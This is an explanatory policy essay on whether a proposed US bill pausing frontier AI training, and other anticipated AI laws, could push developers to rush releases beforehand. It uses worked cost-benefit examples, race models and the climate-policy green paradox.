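# Could a law that slows frontier AI make developers rush to release before it takes effect?

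## Laws that would slow frontier AI, and the gap before they apply

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 is a bill in the US Congress that would stop companies from training the most capable AI models until a new federal department has written safety rules for them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. Like most bills, it became public well before it could apply to anyone. A developer that expects such a law can use that time to release a model sooner than planned, start a large training run early, or buy chips while it is still allowed to. Some people conclude that a law meant to slow AI could therefore speed it up, at least for a while. Whether they are right depends on what developers do before the law applies and how the law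 treats those actions.

### What the pause bill contains

According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill applies to any "advanced AI system", which generally means one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total used to train a model is its training compute, which laws usually use to estimate how capable the model is likely to be. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around twice that threshold. The bill would therefore cover today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and many systems a generation or two behind them. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

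During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on narrower material) or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Read literally, this would let a president who dislikes the department prolong the pause by leaving its posts vacant. Afterwards, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

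Besides the temporary pause, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognition across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples were the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. This part of the bill uses a capability trigger, which brings a duty into force when a model can do a specified thing, regardless of the date or how much computing went into the model. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar also wants the ban to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

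Under the House bill, a person who recklessly breaches certain provisions risks a fine and up to 20 years in prison, and others risk a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under that penalty, a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets tied to a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

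Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, define superintelligence in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release of 23 September defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference matters a lot to a company whose next model might equal people at many tasks but beat them at only some, because that model could meet the first definition but not the second.

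The House sent its version of the bill to the oversight committee, the Senate sent its own to the commerce committee, and neither had left committee in the autumn's reports. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses with it. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the measure under new numbers, possibly with new terms. At the end of 2026, then, a developer can anticipate only a successor bill that nobody has yet filed.

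### How a model reaches the public, and how a law reaches a model

A frontier model takes months to go from a plan to a product. The developer first assembles chips and data and runs the main training, which uses most of the computing. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests, and tests the result. At some point during this process, the company's own staff start using the unreleased model, for instance to write code or do AI research. Finally, the developer releases the model to people outside the company, often to a few selected customers before the general public. Release can come long after training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. So at any given time, a developer may have a model that it has trained and already uses but has not released.

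Before such a law takes effect, a developer could start a training run sooner, cut a run short, or compress the testing between training and release. These carry different risks, and a rule that blocks one may leave another open. The pause bill, as reported, bars new training and the deployment of unreleased systems, which makes it valuable to release a model before the bill takes effect. How to treat models released by that date and those still unreleased is a separate design problem.

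Sponsors of a federal bill announce it, introduce it, and wait for committees to take it up. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. The bill is enacted when it becomes law, but its duties begin to bind on its effective date, which may be the same day or years later. For some laws, an agency must also write detailed rules before anyone knows exactly what compliance requires.

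Lead time is the gap between the moment a rule becomes expected and its effective date. Measuring it from enactment is reasonable for the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose duties for new general-purpose models began a year later. That method would not suit the pause bill, because its sponsors want the pause to be immediate. There might be no gap at all after the president's signature, so any warning would have to come before it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the measure in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September, almost three weeks before the Senate had a bill to read.

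Lead time starts when developers begin to believe a law is coming, so its start is hard to date. A developer who gives a pause a 5 per cent chance has some reason to prepare, and one who gives it a 60 per cent chance has much more. Economists use the term "anticipation effect" for any change in behaviour caused by a rule that is expected but not yet binding. A company might hurry a release, or it might decide not to spend money on a training run that it fears it could never finish.

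### Which rules slow development

Most current AI laws require developers to publish documents, test their models, report accidents or let auditors in. Complying takes money and attention and may delay a release by days or weeks, but a developer that complies can still train and release any model.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a survey of federal and state policy. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in that class at 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the pause bill. The Act is stronger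 than the American state laws because the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, but developers don't need prior approval to release a model.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review. Developers may give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before broader release. Which models qualify depends on classified benchmarks of cyber capability. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit, as Mondaq noted, and a company in a hurry to release can decline the review.

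Congress has had other disclosure proposals before it. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their risk assessment procedures and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours for the most serious, according to the National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Its full title, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, indicates its approach, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

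The pause bill is in a different class, and only one other bill is similar. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on AI's dangers. It would limit the supply of computing power without regulating the models themselves.

| Measure | Effect on developers | Dates |
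|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports; regulator can restrict a model | In force 1 August 2024; duties for new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, from 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | Signature 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | Signature December 2025; effective 1 January 2027 |
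| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Passage by July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review before release | Signature 2 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, evaluation and reporting | Introduction 23 July 2026; not law |
| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Halt to new construction | Introduction 25 March 2026; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Pause on training and on new deployment; permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduction 23 and 24 September 2026; not law |

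The gap between signature and effect is about three months in California and about a year in New York. The EU gave models already on the market two years longer to comply than new ones. This is a form of grandfathering, which means exempting whatever existed before a rule's date or holding it to older, lighter duties. All the binding rules in the table are of the lighter kind, and no country has yet tried a pause on frontier training with a start date known in advance. Evidence from disclosure laws can show how companies respond to a new reporting duty, but it is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that would stop their main business.

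### After the November 2026 elections

Republicans controlled both chambers when the pause bill appeared, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing. Its sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress in November.

Democrats won comfortably. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who helped introduce the House bill, has called for a pause to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

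A majority alone would be far from enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes or a change to the chamber's rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and it is hard to imagine him signing a pause. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. On the November figures, Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

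It is also unclear whether the party wants this bill. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against even a select panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. Work on the FRONTIER Act appears to be more active. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. It would also let states set stricter rules than the federal law, overriding only state laws that are less strict.

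States can still pass their own laws if the president vetoes a federal one, and Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. In Congress, lawmakers of both parties are trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, a must-pass bill that is harder for a president to veto than a standalone measure. Supporters of a federal law could also wait until Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and several possible candidates for 2028 published AI plans this autumn. A developer might reasonably think a federal pause very unlikely in 2027 and quite possible in 2029. If so, the lead time has already begun and will last more than two years, long enough to plan, train and release several models.

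### The rush argument

People who expect a rush argue that a company barred from training or releasing a model after 1 July would have a reason to do both in June. Each developer would face the same deadline and know that its rivals did too, so they would all bring work forward and skimp on testing. The law would then produce a burst of the activity it was meant to restrain.

Critics of the pause bill have so far mostly warned that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitive position, and Casar said that some in the tech industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The rush argument is about the months before a pause starts, not its effects afterward, and it would still apply if every country agreed to pause.

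It also tends to combine three claims: that developers move releases forward to beat the law, that total progress speeds up, and that the law does net harm. Suppose a developer plans to release one model each quarter, and a one-year pause begins on 1 July. Without the law, it would release six models between January and the following June. With the law and no rush, it would release two. With the law and a rush, it would bring the July–September model forward to June and release three. The first claim is true in this example, because a release has moved from after the start date to before it, which is called pull-forward. The second is false, because three releases are fewer than six. The third remains open, because it depends on whether the hurried model does more damage than the three missing ones would have done.

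If the developer had rushed its model out in June because it feared a bill that then died in committee, the public would have got a less tested model with no slowdown to make up for it. This is a serious possibility for a bill facing a near-certain veto, and it complicates the first of the three conclusions people draw from the argument, that legislators should leave frontier AI alone. The Trump administration holds roughly that position for other reasons, chiefly competition with China. But if developers rush because they expect a law, declining to legislate this year removes their reason only if they believe later Congresses will decline too, which is hard to believe after November.

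Others draw the opposite conclusion, that the law should restrict AI at once and leave developers no gap to exploit. Sanders's call to "hit the brakes" is one example, though he bases it on the technology's danger rather than the risk of a rush. But Congress legislates in public, so even a pause that takes effect on signature gives developers notice through the hearings and votes before it. Whether pausing now is better than pausing later also depends on many other factors.

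The remaining conclusion is that the law should be kept but redesigned so that developers gain no lasting advantage by acting early. For example, a statute could apply the same duties to a model whatever its release date, or base them on what the model can do. Any advantage the developer in the example gained by June would then end in July.

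## When moving early pays a developer

Whether a developer would really bring a July model forward to June depends on what the hurry costs and how much of the law it avoids. Suppose a model is due g days after the effective date. Releasing it before that date costs C(g), which includes overtime and extra computing, errors that longer testing would have caught, and the harm to the company's reputation when customers find those errors. Against this, the developer weighs L, its loss if the law catches the model. It should discount L twice: by p, the chance that the rule binds on time, and by e, the share of the rule's burden that an early release escapes. Rushing pays when

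p × e × L > C(g)

The developer pays C(g) whatever Congress does, but it gets the saving only if the rule takes effect.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a pause lasts 180 days and keeping the new model off the market costs the developer $20 million a day, so L is $3.6 billion. The developer puts the chance of the pause at 30 per cent, so p is 0.3. A model released beforehand escapes the pause completely, so e is 1. The expected saving from an early release is then $1.08 billion.

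If the cost of bringing a model forward by g days, C(g), is $1 million × g²/2, then ten days costs $50 million, 30 days $450 million, and 60 days $1.8 billion. The cost reaches $1.08 billion at a little over 46 days, so the developer would rush any model due in the first 46 days of the pause and leave later ones on schedule.

The cost grows with the square of g if the developer chose an original release date close to the most profitable one. Releasing a day or two earlier then makes little difference to profit, because the extra sales roughly make up for the lost polish, but releasing two months earlier means cutting into testing or training. Real costs probably rise less smoothly, with a jump at the point where the developer has to cut the training run short.

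| Change to the example | Expected saving | Rushing pays for models due within about |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.08 billion | 46 days |
| Early release escapes only a quarter of the burden (e = 0.25) | $270 million | 23 days |
| The chance of the pause is 5 per cent | $180 million | 19 days |
| The chance of the pause is 60 per cent | $2.16 billion | 66 days |
| The pause costs half as much (L = $1.8 billion) | $540 million | 33 days |
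| Rushing costs twice as much | $1.08 billion | 33 days |
| The law is certain, but complying costs only $10 million | $10 million | 4 days |

Cutting e from 1 to 0.25 removes three quarters of the reward but only half of the window, because the days nearest the date are the easiest to gain. Legislators would have to cut e to about 0.02 to shrink the window to a week. Still, e is the easiest of these quantities for them to change, because it depends on how the statute treats models already on the market. They have little control over p, and a large L may be unavoidable in a law that stops a company's main business.

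For the pause bill, e is hard to estimate. A developer that released a model the day before the bill took effect could perhaps keep selling it, but could not improve it, because the bill bans modifying covered systems. If customers expect regular updates, selling an unchanged model is worth much less than escaping the bill entirely.

The 5 per cent row shows that even a bill that will probably fail can justify some hurry if its rule would be very costly. But the example leaves out fixed costs. If rearranging a launch cost $200 million however few days it gained, a 5 per cent chance would no longer justify rushing. The last row shows why companies' behaviour before a disclosure law is weak evidence of how they would behave before a pause. A reporting duty that costs $10 million gives a developer reason to move a launch by a few days at most.

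L is also simpler here than it would be in practice. If the pause had a fixed end, a model due 40 days into it would be delayed by only 140 days, and allowing for this cuts the window from 46 days to about 41. A pause with no end date, like the one in the bill, could make L far larger. L would still be limited, because a frontier model that goes unreleased for two years has little value left to lose.

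### How much notice a rush needs

The condition shows whether a developer would want to rush, but not whether it could. If the law takes effect in T days and the model is due g days after that, the developer must fit T + g days of work into T days. With a year's notice, a developer bringing a model forward by 46 days would have to shorten its remaining schedule by about 11 per cent. With ten days' notice, it would have to do 56 days of work in ten.

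If the developer can at best halve the time left before a model's release, it can't bring the release forward by more than the T days of notice. With ten days' notice, it could rush only models due in the first ten days of the pause, even though rushing would be profitable for those due up to day 46. With no notice, it couldn't rush any.

This limit applies only to unfinished models. A company that has already trained a model and is still testing it can release it within days by skipping the remaining tests. A short warning would have given OpenAI enough time to do this at any point in the seven months between GPT-4's training and its release. A law that takes effect soon after companies first expect it can therefore stop them from starting training runs early but still prompt them to release models they have already trained. This may be worse than a rush to train, because companies can save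 time only by cutting tests.

A developer also learns more about p as it waits. A bill with a 5 per cent chance of becoming law while in committee might have a 50 per cent chance after one chamber passes it. Waiting for the vote reduces the risk of rushing to beat a law that never passes, but it leaves less time to rush. A developer with a nearly finished model can wait for better information, while one with a long training run ahead has to decide when the law is still unlikely.

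### A rival with the same deadline

Now suppose two identical developers each have a model due 50 days into the pause. Without a competitor, either would wait, because rushing would cost $1.25 billion and save $1.08 billion. But if only one has a new model on sale when the pause begins, it will take customers from the other, and with them, say, $10 million a day in profit. Over 180 days that is $1.8 billion, or $540 million after allowing for the 30 per cent chance that the pause happens.

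| Expected cost to one developer | Its rival waits | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | $1.08 billion | $1.62 billion |
| It rushes | $0.71 billion | $1.25 billion |

The rival's early release raises the cost of waiting from $1.08 billion to $1.62 billion. Rushing is now cheaper whatever the rival does, so both companies rush, and each ends up $170 million worse off than if both had waited. The window grows from 46 days to about 57. Both companies would be better off if the law made early release pointless, so they might be useful allies for a legislator trying to do that.

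The result changes if a company has to cut its prices so far to win the new customers that it makes no profit on them. Rushing while the other waited would then cost $1.25 billion, more than waiting, so neither company would want to go first. But each would still rush if it expected the other to, so a rumour about a rival's launch could set off a rush that the law alone would not have caused.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not had peer review, develops the case of two rivals more fully, though without a legal deadline. Each company's model improves over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whoever releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. A company with no rival would release at the time tM, when a further day's improvement is no longer worth a further day's delay. With a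 rival, it has to compare going first with a poor model and going second with a good one. If V(t) is the present value of the whole market for a model released at time t, the two choices are equally good at an earlier time, t*, where

α × V(t*) = (1 − α) × V(tM)

In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release takes 70 per cent of the market. A company without a rival would release at 2.40 units of time, but competition brings the first release forward to 0.38. At 0.38 the model has reached about a third of its potential quality, compared with about 91 per cent at 2.40. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change means much. The first release comes earlier when being first brings a larger advantage or when there are more rivals.

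Qi also concludes that both companies release at t*, and offers this as an explanation for clustered launches, but the example doesn't support that conclusion. If both release at 0.38 and split the market, each earns about 0.15 in the paper's units. A company that lets its rival go first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21, so one of them should wait. The model therefore gives a good reason for one company to rush, but a weaker reason for both to do so.

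Qi's most striking claim, about a mandatory wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it, has a similar problem. Qi argues that if developers can't improve the model during the wait, they will announce earlier by the length of the wait, and the public will get a worse model on the same day as before. But a fixed wait reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same proportion, so it shouldn't change the point at which the two are equal. Developers would announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same model would come out later. Qi shows in the appendix that the reduction cancels out, but then draws the opposite conclusion. Qi accepts that a wait improves quality if developers can keep working on the model during it.

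### Speed, safety and sanctions in race models

Other models of technology races treat safety as a separate choice, not just as part of the cost of hurrying. In Han, Pereira and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), two teams work towards a large prize over many rounds. In each round, a team can take precautions, which are slow and cost money, or skip them and move faster. A team that skips them risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

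Whether teams take precautions depends on the size of that risk. Suppose skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. When the chance of disaster is above about 78 per cent, teams take precautions without being told to. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the group would do better if every team took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them. Below 33 per cent, the group does better if every team skips them.

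Sanctions in this model slow down a team that skipped precautions in the previous round. They can help when risk is in the middle range, but when it is low they hold back work that would have benefited the group. Rewards that speed up careful teams avoid this problem. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed another solution in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Teams may sign a binding pledge to take precautions, and only those that break it face sanctions. A regulator then doesn't have to know how risky the technology is before acting.

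The case against blanket sanctions depends heavily on who bears the damage. In these models, a reckless team that causes a disaster loses its own winnings, but bystanders are unharmed. If a rushed release could hurt the public, everyone would gain from skipping precautions under a narrower range of conditions. The timing of the sanction is more relevant to a deadline. Teams are sanctioned a round after the offence, so a team that skips precautions in the last round and wins is never punished. A developer that releases just before a law applies is in much the same position, unless the law also covers models already on the market.

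*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, the companies risk a disaster that would permanently end profits for both. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither company would gain by changing course alone. In a middle range, the companies might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

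Fear of a shared disaster could therefore make companies less willing to rush before a deadline, but only if they think the danger is large. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can build capabilities in private and deploy them later, because the company can gain a bigger lead before its rival responds. Rivals can easily see a public launch before a deadline, but not an early training run.

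An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that neither of two competing companies can restart development after stopping. When the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, each company would stop if the other did. If they are slow to learn of each other's decisions, they continue developing for longer than they otherwise would, and if the delay is long enough, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

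Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of rivalry between labs. The paper covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that outperforms top human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs racing each other get through this period in 18 months, but they take 69 months under a common rule that limits how much of their computing goes to research. Each lab keeps most of the benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the added danger. In the main version of the model, which assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, most of the labs' extra incentive to hurry comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan separately estimates that this contest explains an average of 65 per cent of the added risk of catastrophe in that version, and 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe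 at full speed is only 25 per cent.

The 69 months is only as reliable as the 18 months and the 75 per cent, which are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule matters more here. A law that binds every developer from 1 July can provide that rule only from that date, so in June developers are still competing as before and also face a deadline.

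### The green paradox

Climate economists have studied a similar problem. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that a policy meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels could lead their owners to sell them sooner, which would speed up global warming. He called this the green paradox.

Suppose an oil owner can make $50 on a barrel today, after extraction costs, and expects to make $52.50 by waiting a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the two choices are equally good. If the government then announces a $10-a-barrel tax starting next year, the owner would make only $42.50 by waiting, so it sells today. Other owners do the same, today's price falls, and people burn more oil. Owners stop selling extra oil once the price has fallen so far that selling now is no better than waiting.

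The size of the tax matters less than how it changes over time. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, considers the gap between what producers would receive without the policy and what they would receive under it if they didn't change their plans. If the present value of that gap grows over time, owners sell earlier. If it shrinks, they sell later, and if it stays the same, they don't change their plans. A $10 tax that began today and rose by 5 per cent a year would give our owner no reason to hurry, even though it would take more money overall than a tax that started next year. Likewise, a rule that burdens models equally whether they are released before or after it takes effect gives developers nothing to gain by releasing early, however strict it is.

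Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, distinguish two versions of the claim. In the weak version, owners extract fuel faster in the short run. In the strong version, the present value of total damage from warming also rises. The weak version can be true without the strong one. Extraction gets more expensive as owners use up the easy deposits, so a future tax or a cheaper alternative can make the remaining fuel not worth digging up. The damage avoided by leaving that fuel in the ground may outweigh the damage added by faster extraction early on.

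Sinn believes the paradox explains decades of low oil prices, although he acknowledged in 2015 that there had been very little empirical research on it.

The comparison with AI fails because oil owners are selling from a fixed stock. Sinn contrasts oil, which is already in the ground, with cars, which somebody has to make, and AI models are more like cars. An AI rush is harder to carry out, because an oil owner can often pump faster at modest cost, but a developer can't sell a model it hasn't finished. On the other hand, an AI rush doesn't have to be followed by lower sales, as an oil rush does at some point if the total is fixed. Releasing a model uses up nothing, and the developer can go on to build the next one.

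An anticipation effect can occur without a fixed stock. *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) shows that announcing a carbon tax early can raise emissions before the tax starts, even when fuel isn't scarce. In its model, households change how much they save to keep their consumption steady when the tax arrives, and emissions rise in the meantime. This happens even if households doubt that the government will go through with the tax. *Uncertain Climate Policy and the Green Paradox*, by the same economists, finds a similar effect when nobody knows the start date. Developers aren't households, so the mechanism doesn't carry over, but the results make it harder to dismiss the rush argument just because AI has no equivalent of an oil field or because a bill might fail.

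### Whether early progress lasts

If a developer releases one model early and then keeps to its original schedule, its progress by the end of the year is the same as it would have been. The acceleration lasts only if the rush also improves later models or brings them sooner.

Moving early could benefit a developer because developers use their models to build new ones. If a better model starts writing code and running experiments in June instead of July, research on its successor speeds up a month sooner. The developer might then still be ahead after a quiet period that follows the law's start. Oil is different because burning a barrel today doesn't help anyone find the next one.

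Moving a release forward gives a developer's own research a head start only if the developer finishes training the model earlier. Skipping the last month of tests doesn't help its researchers, because they already use the model. They may even lose some computing power, because the company has to run the model for its customers.

The head start may also be small. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, having it 46 days sooner produces about five days of extra progress. To make up for 180 days without research, the new model would have to make research nearly five times as fast during those 46 days.

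Gan's equations allow a more careful estimate, because they account for AI models speeding up research on later models. The same computing power produces ten times as much research progress at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. The labs spend about 15 months on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second. Gan doesn't consider a temporary halt, but suppose a law stops all capability research for six months after month 12, while the labs' stock of chips keeps growing as Gan assumes. Under the same equations, the labs finish in about month 22.4 instead of month 18.

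If the labs rush during the three months before the halt, they raise the share of their computing that goes to research from half to three quarters, using chips that would otherwise serve customers. They finish in about month 22.1, roughly ten days sooner than without the rush, but the law still delays them by about four months. If the law never arrives, the same rush means they finish about two weeks early, with no halt to offset the gain.

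Those ten days come from the extra chips that the labs took from their customers. Feedback from better models wouldn't produce the gain by itself, because capability in Gan's equations depends on the total research effort so far, regardless of order. If the labs gave the chips back by cutting research to a quarter of their computing for three months after the halt, they would finish in about month 22.8, later than if they had never rushed. They would lose more research than they had gained, because they have more chips after the halt and the same share of computing achieves more.

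So the surge has a lasting effect if it draws on resources that would otherwise have gone to something else, such as money from new investors or chips that would have served customers. If developers only do work sooner that they would have done in later months, the dip that follows can cancel the effect, even though earlier models help to build later ones.

The law is more likely to cause lasting acceleration if it stops training but lets researchers keep using finished models. They could spend the pause writing code, running small experiments below the threshold and planning the next large run. A model that made this work 10 per cent faster would add about 18 days of progress over a 180-day pause. A developer would have good reason to finish a training run before the effective date even if it did not plan to release the model.

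## Why expected rules can also slow developers

A developer that wants to finish a training run before a pause may be unable to because it is already using all its chips. It may also decide that a run is too risky to start while Congress could still forbid it, or hold back to avoid provoking a stricter law. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed parts of their work, though not necessarily for any of these reasons.

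### Companies already near full speed

The earlier example assumed that the developer had some slack, so it could easily bring a model forward by a few days. Suppose instead that a training run takes 100 days on all the chips a company has for research. To finish in 80 days, the company would need 25 per cent more chips, and to finish in 50 it would need twice as many. In practice it would need even more, because chips working on the same run lose time exchanging results.

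Companies order chips in bulk many months ahead and need data centres with enough power to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered data centres. Without more chips and power, a company can speed up one training run only by delaying another or by taking chips away from its customers.

Competition has probably left AI companies little room to speed up further for a legal deadline. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

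These limits mostly apply to training, however, and a company can still release a model sooner by testing it less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks that the company added after the summer, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks slow its releases. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

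A company in a hurry could reverse all of this by skipping the safety cases, turning off some of the monitoring and sending the engineers back to their old jobs. A shortage of chips would therefore limit the size of a rush without making it any safer.

Staff shortages may also matter less than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

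### Waiting to see what the law says

A company can't recover the money it has spent on a training run if a law then stops the run, so it may do better to delay the run until it knows whether the law will pass. Economists call the benefit of keeping the decision open the "option value" of waiting.

Suppose a run costs $1 billion and would produce a model that earns $1.6 billion. In six months, Congress will vote on a pause that would take effect at once, before the run could finish, and make the unfinished run worthless. The developer thinks the pause has a 30 per cent chance of passing. If it starts now, it can expect to make 0.7 × $1.6 billion − $1 billion, or $120 million. If it waits for the vote, the model would earn $300 million less because of the delay, but the developer would spend the $1 billion only if the pause fails. It can then expect to make 0.7 × ($1.3 billion − $1 billion),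 or $210 million. Waiting is better, even though starting now would be profitable on average.

More generally, if p is the chance of the pause, K is the money a pause would waste and D is what the delay costs, waiting pays when

p × K > (1 − p) × D

In the example, the developer should wait if the chance of a pause is above about 23 per cent, so at 5 per cent it should start at once.

The same law can make a developer hurry one model and postpone another. The developer might release a nearly finished model early but put off the large training run for its next one, because that run would continue past the date the law takes effect. Observers would see the early release but could easily miss the delay, and so think the developer was only rushing.

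The argument for waiting is weaker if the developer can recover some of its money. If it could recover half of the $1 billion by turning the chips over to paying customers, starting now would be worth $270 million, more than waiting. The argument also depends on the developer learning something useful soon. A six-month wait for a vote may be worthwhile, but a developer that expects a pause to become plausible only in 2029 can't stop training for two years to find out.

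Good evidence that companies delay spending in this way comes from outside AI. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that companies in 48 countries invested 4.8 per cent less on average in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and companies' growth opportunities. Many countries fix election dates in advance, so a downturn is less likely to explain both the vote and the drop in investment. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) measured policy uncertainty with an index based on newspaper coverage and found that companies invested less when uncertainty was higher, especially if their investments were harder to reverse.

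A fall of about 5 per cent is modest, but an ordinary election rarely threatens to ban a company's main business, so a law that did might have a larger effect. However, AI companies lose more than most by waiting. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

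If uncertainty holds spending back, settling the rules could release it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear AI rules reduce uncertainty, while unclear liability paralyses companies. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, so this is more of an analogy than a finding about AI. Investors did not appear paralysed this autumn, when they put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest on record, 16 days after the November elections.

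### Restraint to keep a stricter law away

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent a law from being passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this behaviour. In its model, the public can force companies to cut pollution, but only by organising a costly political campaign. Companies move first and can voluntarily cut pollution enough that the campaign is no longer worth the cost.

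As a simplified example, suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 100 and a campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 75, the law would add only 25, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies are also better off, as long as providing the 75 is cheaper for them than complying with the law. If the cost of a campaign falls to 10, they have to provide more than 90 to prevent one. A stronger threat therefore produces more restraint, until companies would have to do almost everything the law would demand and no longer have much reason to prevent it.

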